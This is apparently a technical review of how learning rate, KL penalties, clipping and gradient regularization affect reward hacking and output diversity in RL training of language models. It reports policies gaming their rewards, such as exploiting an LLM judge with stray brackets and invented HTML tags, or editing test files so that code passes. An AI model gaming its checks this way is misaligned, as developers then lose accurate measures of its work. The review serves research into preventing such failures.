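Few studies that compare penalties or clipping rules also vary the learning rate on its own, and most of those that do report accuracy rather than KL. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful learning-rate sweeps in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent without a KL penalty on simple browser tasks, most of which it had already learned through supervised fine-tuning. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps at each of three learning rates.

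| Learning rate | Web agent's success rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 49.1% | 42.3% |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 52.7% | 45.4%, still rising |
| $10^{-5}$ | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0% | Not tested |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | Not tested | 47.8% at step 30, then 37.2% |

A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ worked best for the math model but clearly harmed the web agent, so no single value is safe for every task. The web agent's small gain at the lowest rate could be chance, since Gan and colleagues scored only 55 episodes per run. Its losses at the higher rates are too large to be chance.

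In the web-agent experiments, changing the KL weight, the clipping range or the initialization moved the success rate by at most two points. The learning rate mattered far more. Gradually raising the rate and then lowering it prevented the collapse, and runs at moderate rates dipped and recovered. On tasks where the agent already did better when sampling than when always choosing its most likely action, the same recipe raised success by as much as 22 points. The training method could therefore work, but it could improve little on tasks the agent had mostly learned.

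Gan and colleagues also tested which weight changes caused the damage by restoring parts of the degraded agent to their values before RL. Restoring either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers repaired its performance, but restoring the embeddings made no difference, even though they accounted for most of the total weight movement. This is direct evidence that the distance weights move is a poor measure of how the model's behavior changes.

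Hou's results show that the learning rate affects more than speed once it is too large. The failed run took 80 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$, so its learning rate summed over steps was 0.0024. Two longer runs took 200 steps at $10^{-5}$, for a sum of 0.0020, and finished at 52.0% and 53.6%. The failed run scored about 15 points lower, even though the limit on total movement was similar. A gradient describes only the policy's immediate surroundings, so a large step can go beyond the region where it is informative. The failed run had a single random seed, but the gap is large compared with the differences between seeds in the longer runs.

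Smaller differences in learning rate have less consistent effects. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on stale responses did better at $5\times10^{-6}$ than at $10^{-5}$ on two measures of math performance, but worse on another.

Ackermann and colleagues also swept the learning rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They compared a KL penalty of β = 0.1 with gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients to steer training toward flatter regions of the reward. Every run used one of these two methods, so the sweep can't show how well a small learning rate limits drift by itself.

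Their math experiments address that question more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.05. With a rule-based checker, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without the penalty and 72.4% with it. They then replaced the checker with a small language model acting as judge. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it. All four runs used the same learning rate. It was low enough for stable training when the reward was accurate, but without the penalty it did not stop the policy from learning to fool the judge.

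## Which controls prevent reward hacking?

None of the three controls reliably prevents reward hacking. A KL penalty can deter an exploit that the starting model would almost never produce, but only at strengths that many training recipes for reasoning models don't use. A small learning rate and ratio clipping slow an exploit's spread. Some of the best recent results come from a different control, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the weights change slightly.

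### True reward as the policy moves

The usual baseline is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and had it label 100,000 comparisons between responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout. Tracking it with human raters would have been very expensive.

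The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, the curve they fitted to the gold score in RL is

$$
R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),
$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Relative to that peak, the curve has the same shape for any positive $a$ and $b$:

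| KL, relative to KL at the peak | Gain in gold score, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

A developer who stops training at half or double the best KL loses less than a tenth of the possible gain, but the loss grows quickly outside that range.

As noted earlier, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so it acted much like early stopping. If this holds generally, β, the learning rate and the number of steps all just determine where a run ends up on the same curve of gold score against KL. The penalty's main advantage would be convenience, because a penalized run can settle near its stopping point without anyone halting it.

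The experiment could detect only exploits that fooled the proxy reward model but not the gold model. Later work also found policies that differed in quality at the same KL, for example when the reference model was reset.

### When a penalty deters a rare exploit

A curve of average scores doesn't show what happens to a particular exploit. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit with probability $p$, and it earns Δ more reward than any other response. At the reward-tilted optimum, its odds are $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. It makes up more than half of the policy's responses when

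$$
\beta<\frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} .
$$

For a one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1, the threshold is $1/13.8\approx0.072$.

| Probability in the starting model | The exploit dominates when β is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.048 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.036 |

The exploit's probability rises sharply as β falls past the threshold. The one-in-a-million exploit has a probability of 2% at β = 0.1, 21% at 0.08, 62% at 0.07 and 95% at 0.06. The threshold depends on the logarithm of $p$, so rarity gives limited protection. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty keeps an exploit's probability below 50% only if the starting model would produce it less than once in 72 billion responses.

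These thresholds apply to the intended penalty. With GRPO's usual $k_3$ penalty, which follows the forward KL, an exploit with the same advantage would dominate at any β below 0.5, no matter how rare it was.

The formula also assumes that the exploit earns more than an honest answer. With a checker that awards only 0 or 1, a correct answer earns as much as an exploit, and the optimum preserves the starting model's ratio of exploits to correct answers. If the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time and uses an exploit once in a million attempts, the optimum has one exploit for every 200,000 correct answers at any β. But if it solves the problem only once in a billion attempts, 99.9% of the rewarded responses are exploits. Recipes that select very hard problems, as *GLM-5*'s did in math and science, therefore depend more on an accurate checker.

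The policy also has to sample an exploit before RL can reinforce it. In a run of 1,000 batches with 8,192 responses each, a one-in-a-million exploit would come up about eight times if its probability stayed the same. A run a tenth as long might never sample it. Training for fewer steps can therefore limit hacking even when the KL coefficient β is too small to prevent it.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

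A reward model's scores may have no upper limit, so Δ can be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

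For example, suppose the starting model's probability of producing a response that the reward model overrates by more than $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy could behave normally most of the time and produce such responses with probability $1/\sqrt t$:

| Error in the reward, $t$ | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | About 100 | 0.13 nats |
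| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.01% | About 10,000 | 0.003 nats |

The gain in reward grows while the KL divergence shrinks, so no positive β is large enough to prevent reward hacking. In the formula for the reward-tilted optimum, the total $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ becomes infinite. Normally distributed errors don't cause this problem. If their standard deviation is 1, raising the average error by $s$ requires a KL divergence of at least $s^2/2$ nats, so the KL penalty eventually exceeds the gain.

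The theorem limits what a KL penalty can guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical reward models fail this way. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in open reward models, and their results were consistent with light-tailed errors. Capping the reward also rules out the unlimited case, and a checker that awards 0 or 1 is already capped.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead:

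$$
\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1 .
$$

Because the chi-squared divergence squares the probability, it heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the first row of the table above, it is about 10,000, while the KL divergence is 0.13 nats.

This divergence also gives a guarantee. Rescale the proxy and true rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's responses, and let $r$ be their correlation there. Then

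$$
\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).
$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, and the proxy reward rises by 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that a chi-squared penalty reduced reward hacking more than a KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF.

A chi-squared penalty has the disadvantage of limiting rare good answers as well as rare exploits. At a weight of 0.04, the optimal policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to only about 14 in a million. But it also raises the probability of a correct solution found once in a thousand attempts to only about 1.4%, whereas a KL penalty of the same weight would allow that solution to become almost certain. A chi-squared penalty should therefore work better on tasks the starting model already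 does fairly well than on hard problems it rarely solves.

### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient because they hypothesized that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks. Suppose the proxy reward near a peak is $1-cx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the peak along one direction in the weights, and that training noise keeps the policy at about $x=0.05$. The gradient then has size 0.1 near a broad peak with $c=1$ and size 10 near a sharp peak with $c=100$. A penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared gradient, with $\gamma=0.01$, subtracts 0.00005 from the reward near the broad peak and 0.5 near the sharp one.

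The penalty's own gradient would normally require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with an extra gradient computation:

1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights slightly along $g_1$, by $h g_1$, to a nearby policy with a slightly higher loss.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ there, using the same responses.
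4. Restore the original weights and update them with

$$
g=g_1+\gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{h}.
$$

In the math experiments, both γ and $h$ were 0.001, so the combined gradient was $g_2$, apart from limits on gradient size. This means the policy learned from the gradient at a nearby, slightly worse policy. On the hardware used, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

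The gradient regularization experiments used the GSM8K setup described earlier, with policies of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and either a rule-based checker or an LLM judge. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy, which the judge did not determine.

| Regularization | Checker, 0.5B policy | Checker, 1.5B policy | LLM judge, 0.5B policy | LLM judge, 1.5B policy |
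|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty clearly protected the larger policy. With the judge, the smaller policy scored 3.5 points higher with the penalty than without it, but scores varied by about that much between seeds. With the accurate checker, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points, perhaps because it kept the model near a starting point that solved only 3% of the problems.

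Gradient regularization did best in every column of the table, but the comparison was not entirely even. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty for these tasks, and they used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for gradient regularization and $3\times10^{-6}$ for the other runs. The results are good evidence that a policy can avoid hacking without an anchor, but weaker evidence that gradient regularization beats the best possible KL penalty.

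They also found that a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did as well as an unregularized policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took about the same time, 84 and 88 minutes.

On the harder MATH dataset, with a rule-based reward, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 57.6%, compared with 54.8% for GRPO without regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularized model got worse on all but the easiest of five difficulty groups. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, in which the policy focuses on easy questions. The evidence for that is thin. Accuracy also fell by 2.3 points on the second-easiest group, and general instability could explain the pattern.

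In the LLM-judge runs without regularization, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its size could serve as a warning sign. However, a proxy might have a broad, flat region of wrong answers. Gradient regularization could lead the policy there, and monitoring the gradient would then be misleading.

### Whether a penalty adds anything to early stopping

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for RLHF research. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to label the reward model's training data and to judge the finished policies against reference responses. They stopped each run early based on its win rate on the training prompts.

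| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added 4 to 9 points, whereas the second and third rows should be similar if it did nothing beyond early stopping. This is some of the clearest evidence that a penalty can improve a policy's true quality, although the table has no margins of error. It is unclear why the penalty helped here and not in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since both studies trained policies against a learned reward model.

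Gradient regularization again did best. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its advantage was largest with the weakest reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the strongest one. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, so these win rates can't show whether responses exploit its preferences.

### When a penalty preserves an exploit

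A penalty for drifting from the starting model also preserves that model's bad habits. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) demonstrated this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters trained to multiply single digits. The 64 problems each had 100 possible answers, few enough to compute the model's probabilities exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some versions each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several or all problems shared one.

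Hacking here means the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over problems. It was 12.8% before RL. After RL without a penalty, it fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and true accuracy reached about 97%. When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, hacking averaged 16% and true accuracy was 84%, with large differences between seeds.

This happens because the network uses the same weights for every problem. If the checker accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, training on those 63 makes "37" less likely on all 64. Training has no such effect if the checker accepts "37" on every problem. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network, the amount of hacking no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer accepted by the checker.

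A strong KL penalty kept RL from reducing reward hacking. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned hacking to its level before RL and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The theory predicts this, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers among those the reward accepts. If 12.8% of those were wrong at the start, the optimal policy can't exceed about 87% accuracy at any β. The same pull toward the starting model should help when training would otherwise amplify an exploit.

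The learning rate also had a large effect. The next table shows the change in hacking after 400 steps without a penalty. The last column gives the checker's average reward when all problems shared the wrong answer.

| Learning rate | Separate wrong answers | One shared wrong answer | Checker's reward, shared case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | −10 points | −5 points | 0.997 |
| $10^{-3}$ | −10 points | +3 points | 1.000 |
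| $3\times10^{-3}$ | −10 points | +60 points | 1.000 |
| $10^{-2}$ | +21 points | +87 points | 1.000 |

In the earlier example with a single log-odds value, the learning rate changed only the speed of training. Here it also seems to affect which policy training reaches. More steps at a low rate might eventually produce more hacking, but the checker's reward was already near its maximum, so little gradient was left to cause it. The lowest rate produced the least hacking and only slightly less reward.

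These results come from a very small model with exploits that the researchers planted, so the numbers won't carry over to large language models. But large models also share weights, which could affect which faults in a checker matter most. Another test compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the wrong answer that all problems shared, and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

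### Hackable tests for code

Some faults in coding rewards are specific to one task, such as a test suite that accepts a wrong program because it misses a case. Others can be exploited on every task, such as an agent's ability to edit the test file. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this difference might explain why studies of reward hacking disagree, though they haven't tested the idea on language models.

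*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on leaky and hardened test suites. Its results suggest that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones the starting model already wrote. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a model that could edit the test file. Making hacks about 1% of the demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning was enough to prime the model to hack during RL.

If such fine-tuning left a model using an exploit 1% of the time, a KL penalty would need β above 0.22, more than five times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, to keep the exploit from dominating on tasks the model couldn't otherwise solve. Removing the demonstrations or protecting the test file would probably work better. To measure what the penalty adds, researchers could train on the same leaky test suite at several values of β and score the resulting programs with hidden tests.

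### Drifting toward empty answers

In some failures, the policy learns to give responses that avoid the task. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models to stick to the evidence when a user pushed them to agree. Their reward came largely from a model that detects whether one text supports or contradicts another. At first, the policy converged on short, hedging answers, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400.

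One study prevented reward hacking by fine-tuning the model on good answers before RL and setting the KL penalty coefficient to β = 0.2, which is high compared with reasoning recipes. Lower values led to collapse. The study also added a reward term that penalizes hedging, because a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not the direction.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the penalty stops working as the policy drifts. The reward rule, meant to reduce made-up answers, gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the chance of being right is $q$, the reward for answering averages $m=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$. Answering is therefore better than declining only when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 82% at λ = 4.5.

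Let $P$ be the probability that the policy answers, $v$ the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ their value in the starting model. The gradients of the reward and the KL divergence are

$$
\frac{\partial\,\text{reward}}{\partial v}=P(1-P)\,m,
\qquad
\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial v}=P(1-P)\,(v-v_0).
$$

The gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the policy answers. This factor approaches zero as $P$ does, so once the policy has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty can quickly make it answer again.

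The KL penalty for refusing everything is also small. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, never answering gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.1$ nats, which lowers the reward by 0.02 at β = 0.01. If the starting model's answers are right 55% of the time, each one loses about 1.5 points on average at λ = 4.5, so refusing everything scores far better than the starting model. The best policy would still answer the questions it knows. But training on the questions it gets wrong lowers the probability of answering in general, because the model uses the same weights for all questions.

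Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with short factual questions. They chose a training mixture on which answering every question loses points. On held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

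This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the score measures what the developers want and a better policy would score higher. The danger is similar, though, since the average reward rises while the model becomes less useful. Che and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The deployed system then withholds low-confidence answers.

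The forward KL penalty, by contrast, has gradient $\beta(P-P_0)$ with respect to $v$, where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability of answering, so the gradient doesn't vanish as $P$ approaches 0. GRPO's usual $k_3$ penalty should therefore resist this collapse better than the intended penalty does, even though it is worse at deterring rare exploits. The protection is still weak when β is small. In the example above, the forward KL with β = 0.01 would keep the answer rate at only about 0.6%.

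### Time to notice an exploit

Clipping and a small learning rate help against reward hacking mainly because they can slow its spread, which gives developers time to find the exploit and stop the run or repair the reward. Neither changes which response earns the highest reward.

Suppose an exploit has reached 5% of responses. Someone who reads 60 responses has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If clipping held exactly and let the exploit's probability grow by 20% per batch, it would rise from 5% to 95% in 17 batches. If smaller steps held the growth to 5% per batch, the same rise would take 61 batches. A team that reads samples every 50 batches could miss the whole rise at 20% growth but would probably catch it at 5%.

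In practice, clipping often causes less delay than this because ratios can overshoot the limit. It causes none when each batch gets only one update, as in Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs.

Extra time also helps only if developers track something other than the training reward. In the multiplication experiments, the checker's reward was 1.000 whether hacking rose by 3 points or 60. Reading samples, running hidden tests or scoring checkpoints on a separate benchmark could expose the problem, as AlpacaEval did in Qi and colleagues' RLHF run.

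## Which controls preserve diversity?

Ratio clipping has the clearest demonstrated effect on diversity, but its usual upper limit reduces diversity. That limit lowers entropy, and loosening it raises entropy and often pass@k. A KL penalty toward the starting model should keep equally good answers in their original proportions, but its effect on pass@k in experiments has been inconsistent. A smaller learning rate probably only delays the loss of diversity.

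The loss of diversity predates reasoning models. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of RLHF by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that RL improves quality but reduces diversity. The KL penalty was standard in RLHF at the time, so there was early reason to doubt that it preserves diversity.

### Why maximizing reward narrows the output

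Suppose a problem has two equally good answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability 0.09 and B with probability 0.01, and is wrong the rest of the time. A checker awards 1 for either right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Training favors A because the policy samples it nine times as often as B, even though the objective doesn't favor either answer. The table shows plain gradient ascent on a simple model with one adjustable score each for A, B and a wrong answer.

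| Share of right answers | Ratio of A to B | Chance of seeing B in 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 25 to 1 | 18% |
| 90% | 73 to 1 | 12% |
| 99% | 238 to 1 | 4% |

B gains probability at first because the policy is moving away from wrong answers. Once few wrong answers remain, A grows by taking probability from B, and the ratio of A to B keeps rising for as long as training continues.

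*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the example, each sample of B would receive nine times the reward of a sample of A, which makes up for B being nine times rarer. This is harder to apply to language models, because many texts can lead to the same answer and the software would have to estimate their combined probability.

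### What the measures capture

Entropy, pass@k and semantic variety can move in different directions. Entropy counts differences in wording as well as meaning. Pass@k ignores variety among right answers, so a policy that solves every problem with the same method gets a perfect score. Measures of semantic variety compare what responses mean, for example by converting each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distance between the lists.

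GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model and measured diversity in several ways. After GRPO, the variety of word sequences had risen from 0.413 to 0.497, but semantic variety had fallen from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96. Someone who measured only word sequences would have concluded that RL made the model more diverse.

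Song and Zhu measured entropy over the choices their agents made, such as which safety test to run next, so that differences in wording would not affect the measurement. Reward rose during training, and this entropy fell in the later rounds despite a KL penalty. They reset the reference model after each round, so the result is weak evidence about KL penalties with a fixed reference model.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

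A KL penalty changes the example because it gives the objective a single best policy. Equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio at the reward-tilted optimum, so A and B stay at 9 to 1 for every positive β:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 4.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.04 | 90.0% | 10.0% | Below 0.001% |

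GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that when a rare right answer and a common one earn equal rewards, the KL penalty never makes the rare one more likely relative to the common one, and that lowering β, the penalty's weight, doesn't help.

"Designed to mode collapse" is a strong description of this result, because the optimum preserves the starting model's diversity among right answers. At a ratio of 9 to 1, ten samples would include B about 65% of the time, compared with 4% in the unpenalized run at 99% accuracy. The optimum can't add diversity, however, so if the starting model favored A by a million to one, the optimum would too.

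*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability, but that probability could be one in a trillion, too low for the answer to appear in practice. The two papers agree on the mathematics but define collapse differently.

Small differences in reward cause more trouble. Suppose the reward for A drops to 0.9 while B still earns 1. The optimal ratio of A to B becomes

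$$
\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=9\,e^{-0.1/\beta}.
$$

At β = 0.1, A is still 3.3 times as likely as B. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.046, and at β = 0.01 the optimal policy makes B about 2,400 times as likely as A. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward changes the ratio by a factor of about $10^{43}$. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a weak penalty leaves almost all the probability on whichever response scores slightly higher.

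GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. They trained with several KL penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to produce.

This is worse than the theory predicts, since the optimum should have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, the likely cause is that training reinforces whichever answer the policy samples more, as in the unpenalized example. A penalty with β between 0.001 and 0.03 is too weak to correct this within a run of ordinary length.

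Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives extra reward to good answers that the reference model considers unlikely. For good answers, it replaces the reward with

$$
\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} ,
$$

where $z$ is the good answer in the batch that the reference model finds most likely. In the original example at β = 0.1, A still earns 1 and B earns 1.22, which is exactly enough to make them equally likely at the optimum. Many of the runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

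MARA's benefits were less clear on realistic tasks. In the chat experiment, the better version of MARA raised the number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25, but its answers were no more semantically varied than GRPO's. In one drug-design task, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they were no more varied in structure.

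### Forward and reverse KL

The intended penalty is the reverse KL, whereas GRPO's $k_3$ loss follows the forward KL. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering", which suggests that the forward KL should preserve more diversity.

That intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks by minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL spreads it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a more flexible distribution can match both peaks under either divergence, and language models are very flexible. They also show that the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers stays the same under both penalties.

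The two penalties differ more in how they treat low-scoring responses, which the forward KL preserves better. In the example with equal rewards, it leaves the probability of a wrong answer at about 3.6% at β = 0.04. This reduces accuracy somewhat on that problem, but an approach that fails there may work on another problem, so keeping it available could improve pass@k on that one.

The choice of samples for the KL penalty also matters during training. A forward KL penalty can use text from the starting model, so it can restore a response that the policy has stopped giving. A penalty computed on the policy's own samples, such as GRPO's usual $k_3$ penalty, can't do this because the lost response never appears in them.

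### Pass@k with and without a penalty

The result described earlier from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* counts against a small KL penalty at pass@128. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, and on Spider, a related benchmark. They also trained Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems. The math columns in the table below show pass@k averaged over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

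| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, Llama | Math, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | Not reported | 68.0% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 70.4% |
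| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 54.2% | 70.7% |

"Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely next token. RL greatly improved the greedy score on Bird, but every method in the table lowered pass@16 on both SQL benchmarks.

The reverse KL penalty had no consistent effect in these comparisons. Compared with GRPO without a penalty, it raised pass@16 by 4 points on Bird, made no difference on Spider, and lowered the Llama math average by 2 points. A stronger penalty was not an option, because at weights above 0.02 the reverse-KL model no longer learned better than DAPO.

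The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon versions did better, but besides changing the divergence, they applied the penalty and the reward to different prompts. Before training, Li, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model. Prompts that it usually got right (at least six times out of eight for Llama, seven for Qwen) received only the divergence penalty, computed on stored correct answers. The remaining prompts received only the reward. On a stored answer, the forward KL has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning, so this version in effect fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers while it learns harder problems from the reward.

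Rehearsal on a small share of the prompts was enough to preserve diversity. One Jensen–Shannon run applied the penalty only to the 692 of 8,958 prompts that the starting model solved in all eight attempts. Its pass@16 was 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider. Applying both the reward and the penalty to every prompt raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the starting model, but lowered the greedy score to 57.4%, below plain GRPO.

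Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested a family of divergences that approaches the forward KL as a parameter α increases. Between α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider. If these runs divided the prompts the same way, they are the fairest test of the divergence itself, and they suggest a modest benefit from moving toward the forward KL.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL has to narrow what a model can solve. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers that report new abilities after RL, including ProRL. ProRL's developers credit the KL penalty with keeping entropy stable, but they also raised the upper clipping limit, so their recipe doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

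### How clipping changes entropy

A symmetric clipping range lets a rare token's probability rise only slightly, and *DAPO*'s higher upper limit allows only a little more. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, point out that the higher limit also lets common tokens' probabilities rise further. A token with a probability of 0.8 could rise to 0.96 under the usual limit and to 1 under DAPO's. They propose a range that widens for rare tokens. With their suggested setting, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.024, and one at 0.8 to just over 0.92.

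Park and colleagues separated the effects of the two limits. Their explanation is that language models usually give one candidate for the next token most of the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before RL and 92% after 360 steps. A token with such a high probability can't easily move outside the clipping range, so most tokens that reach a limit are rare.

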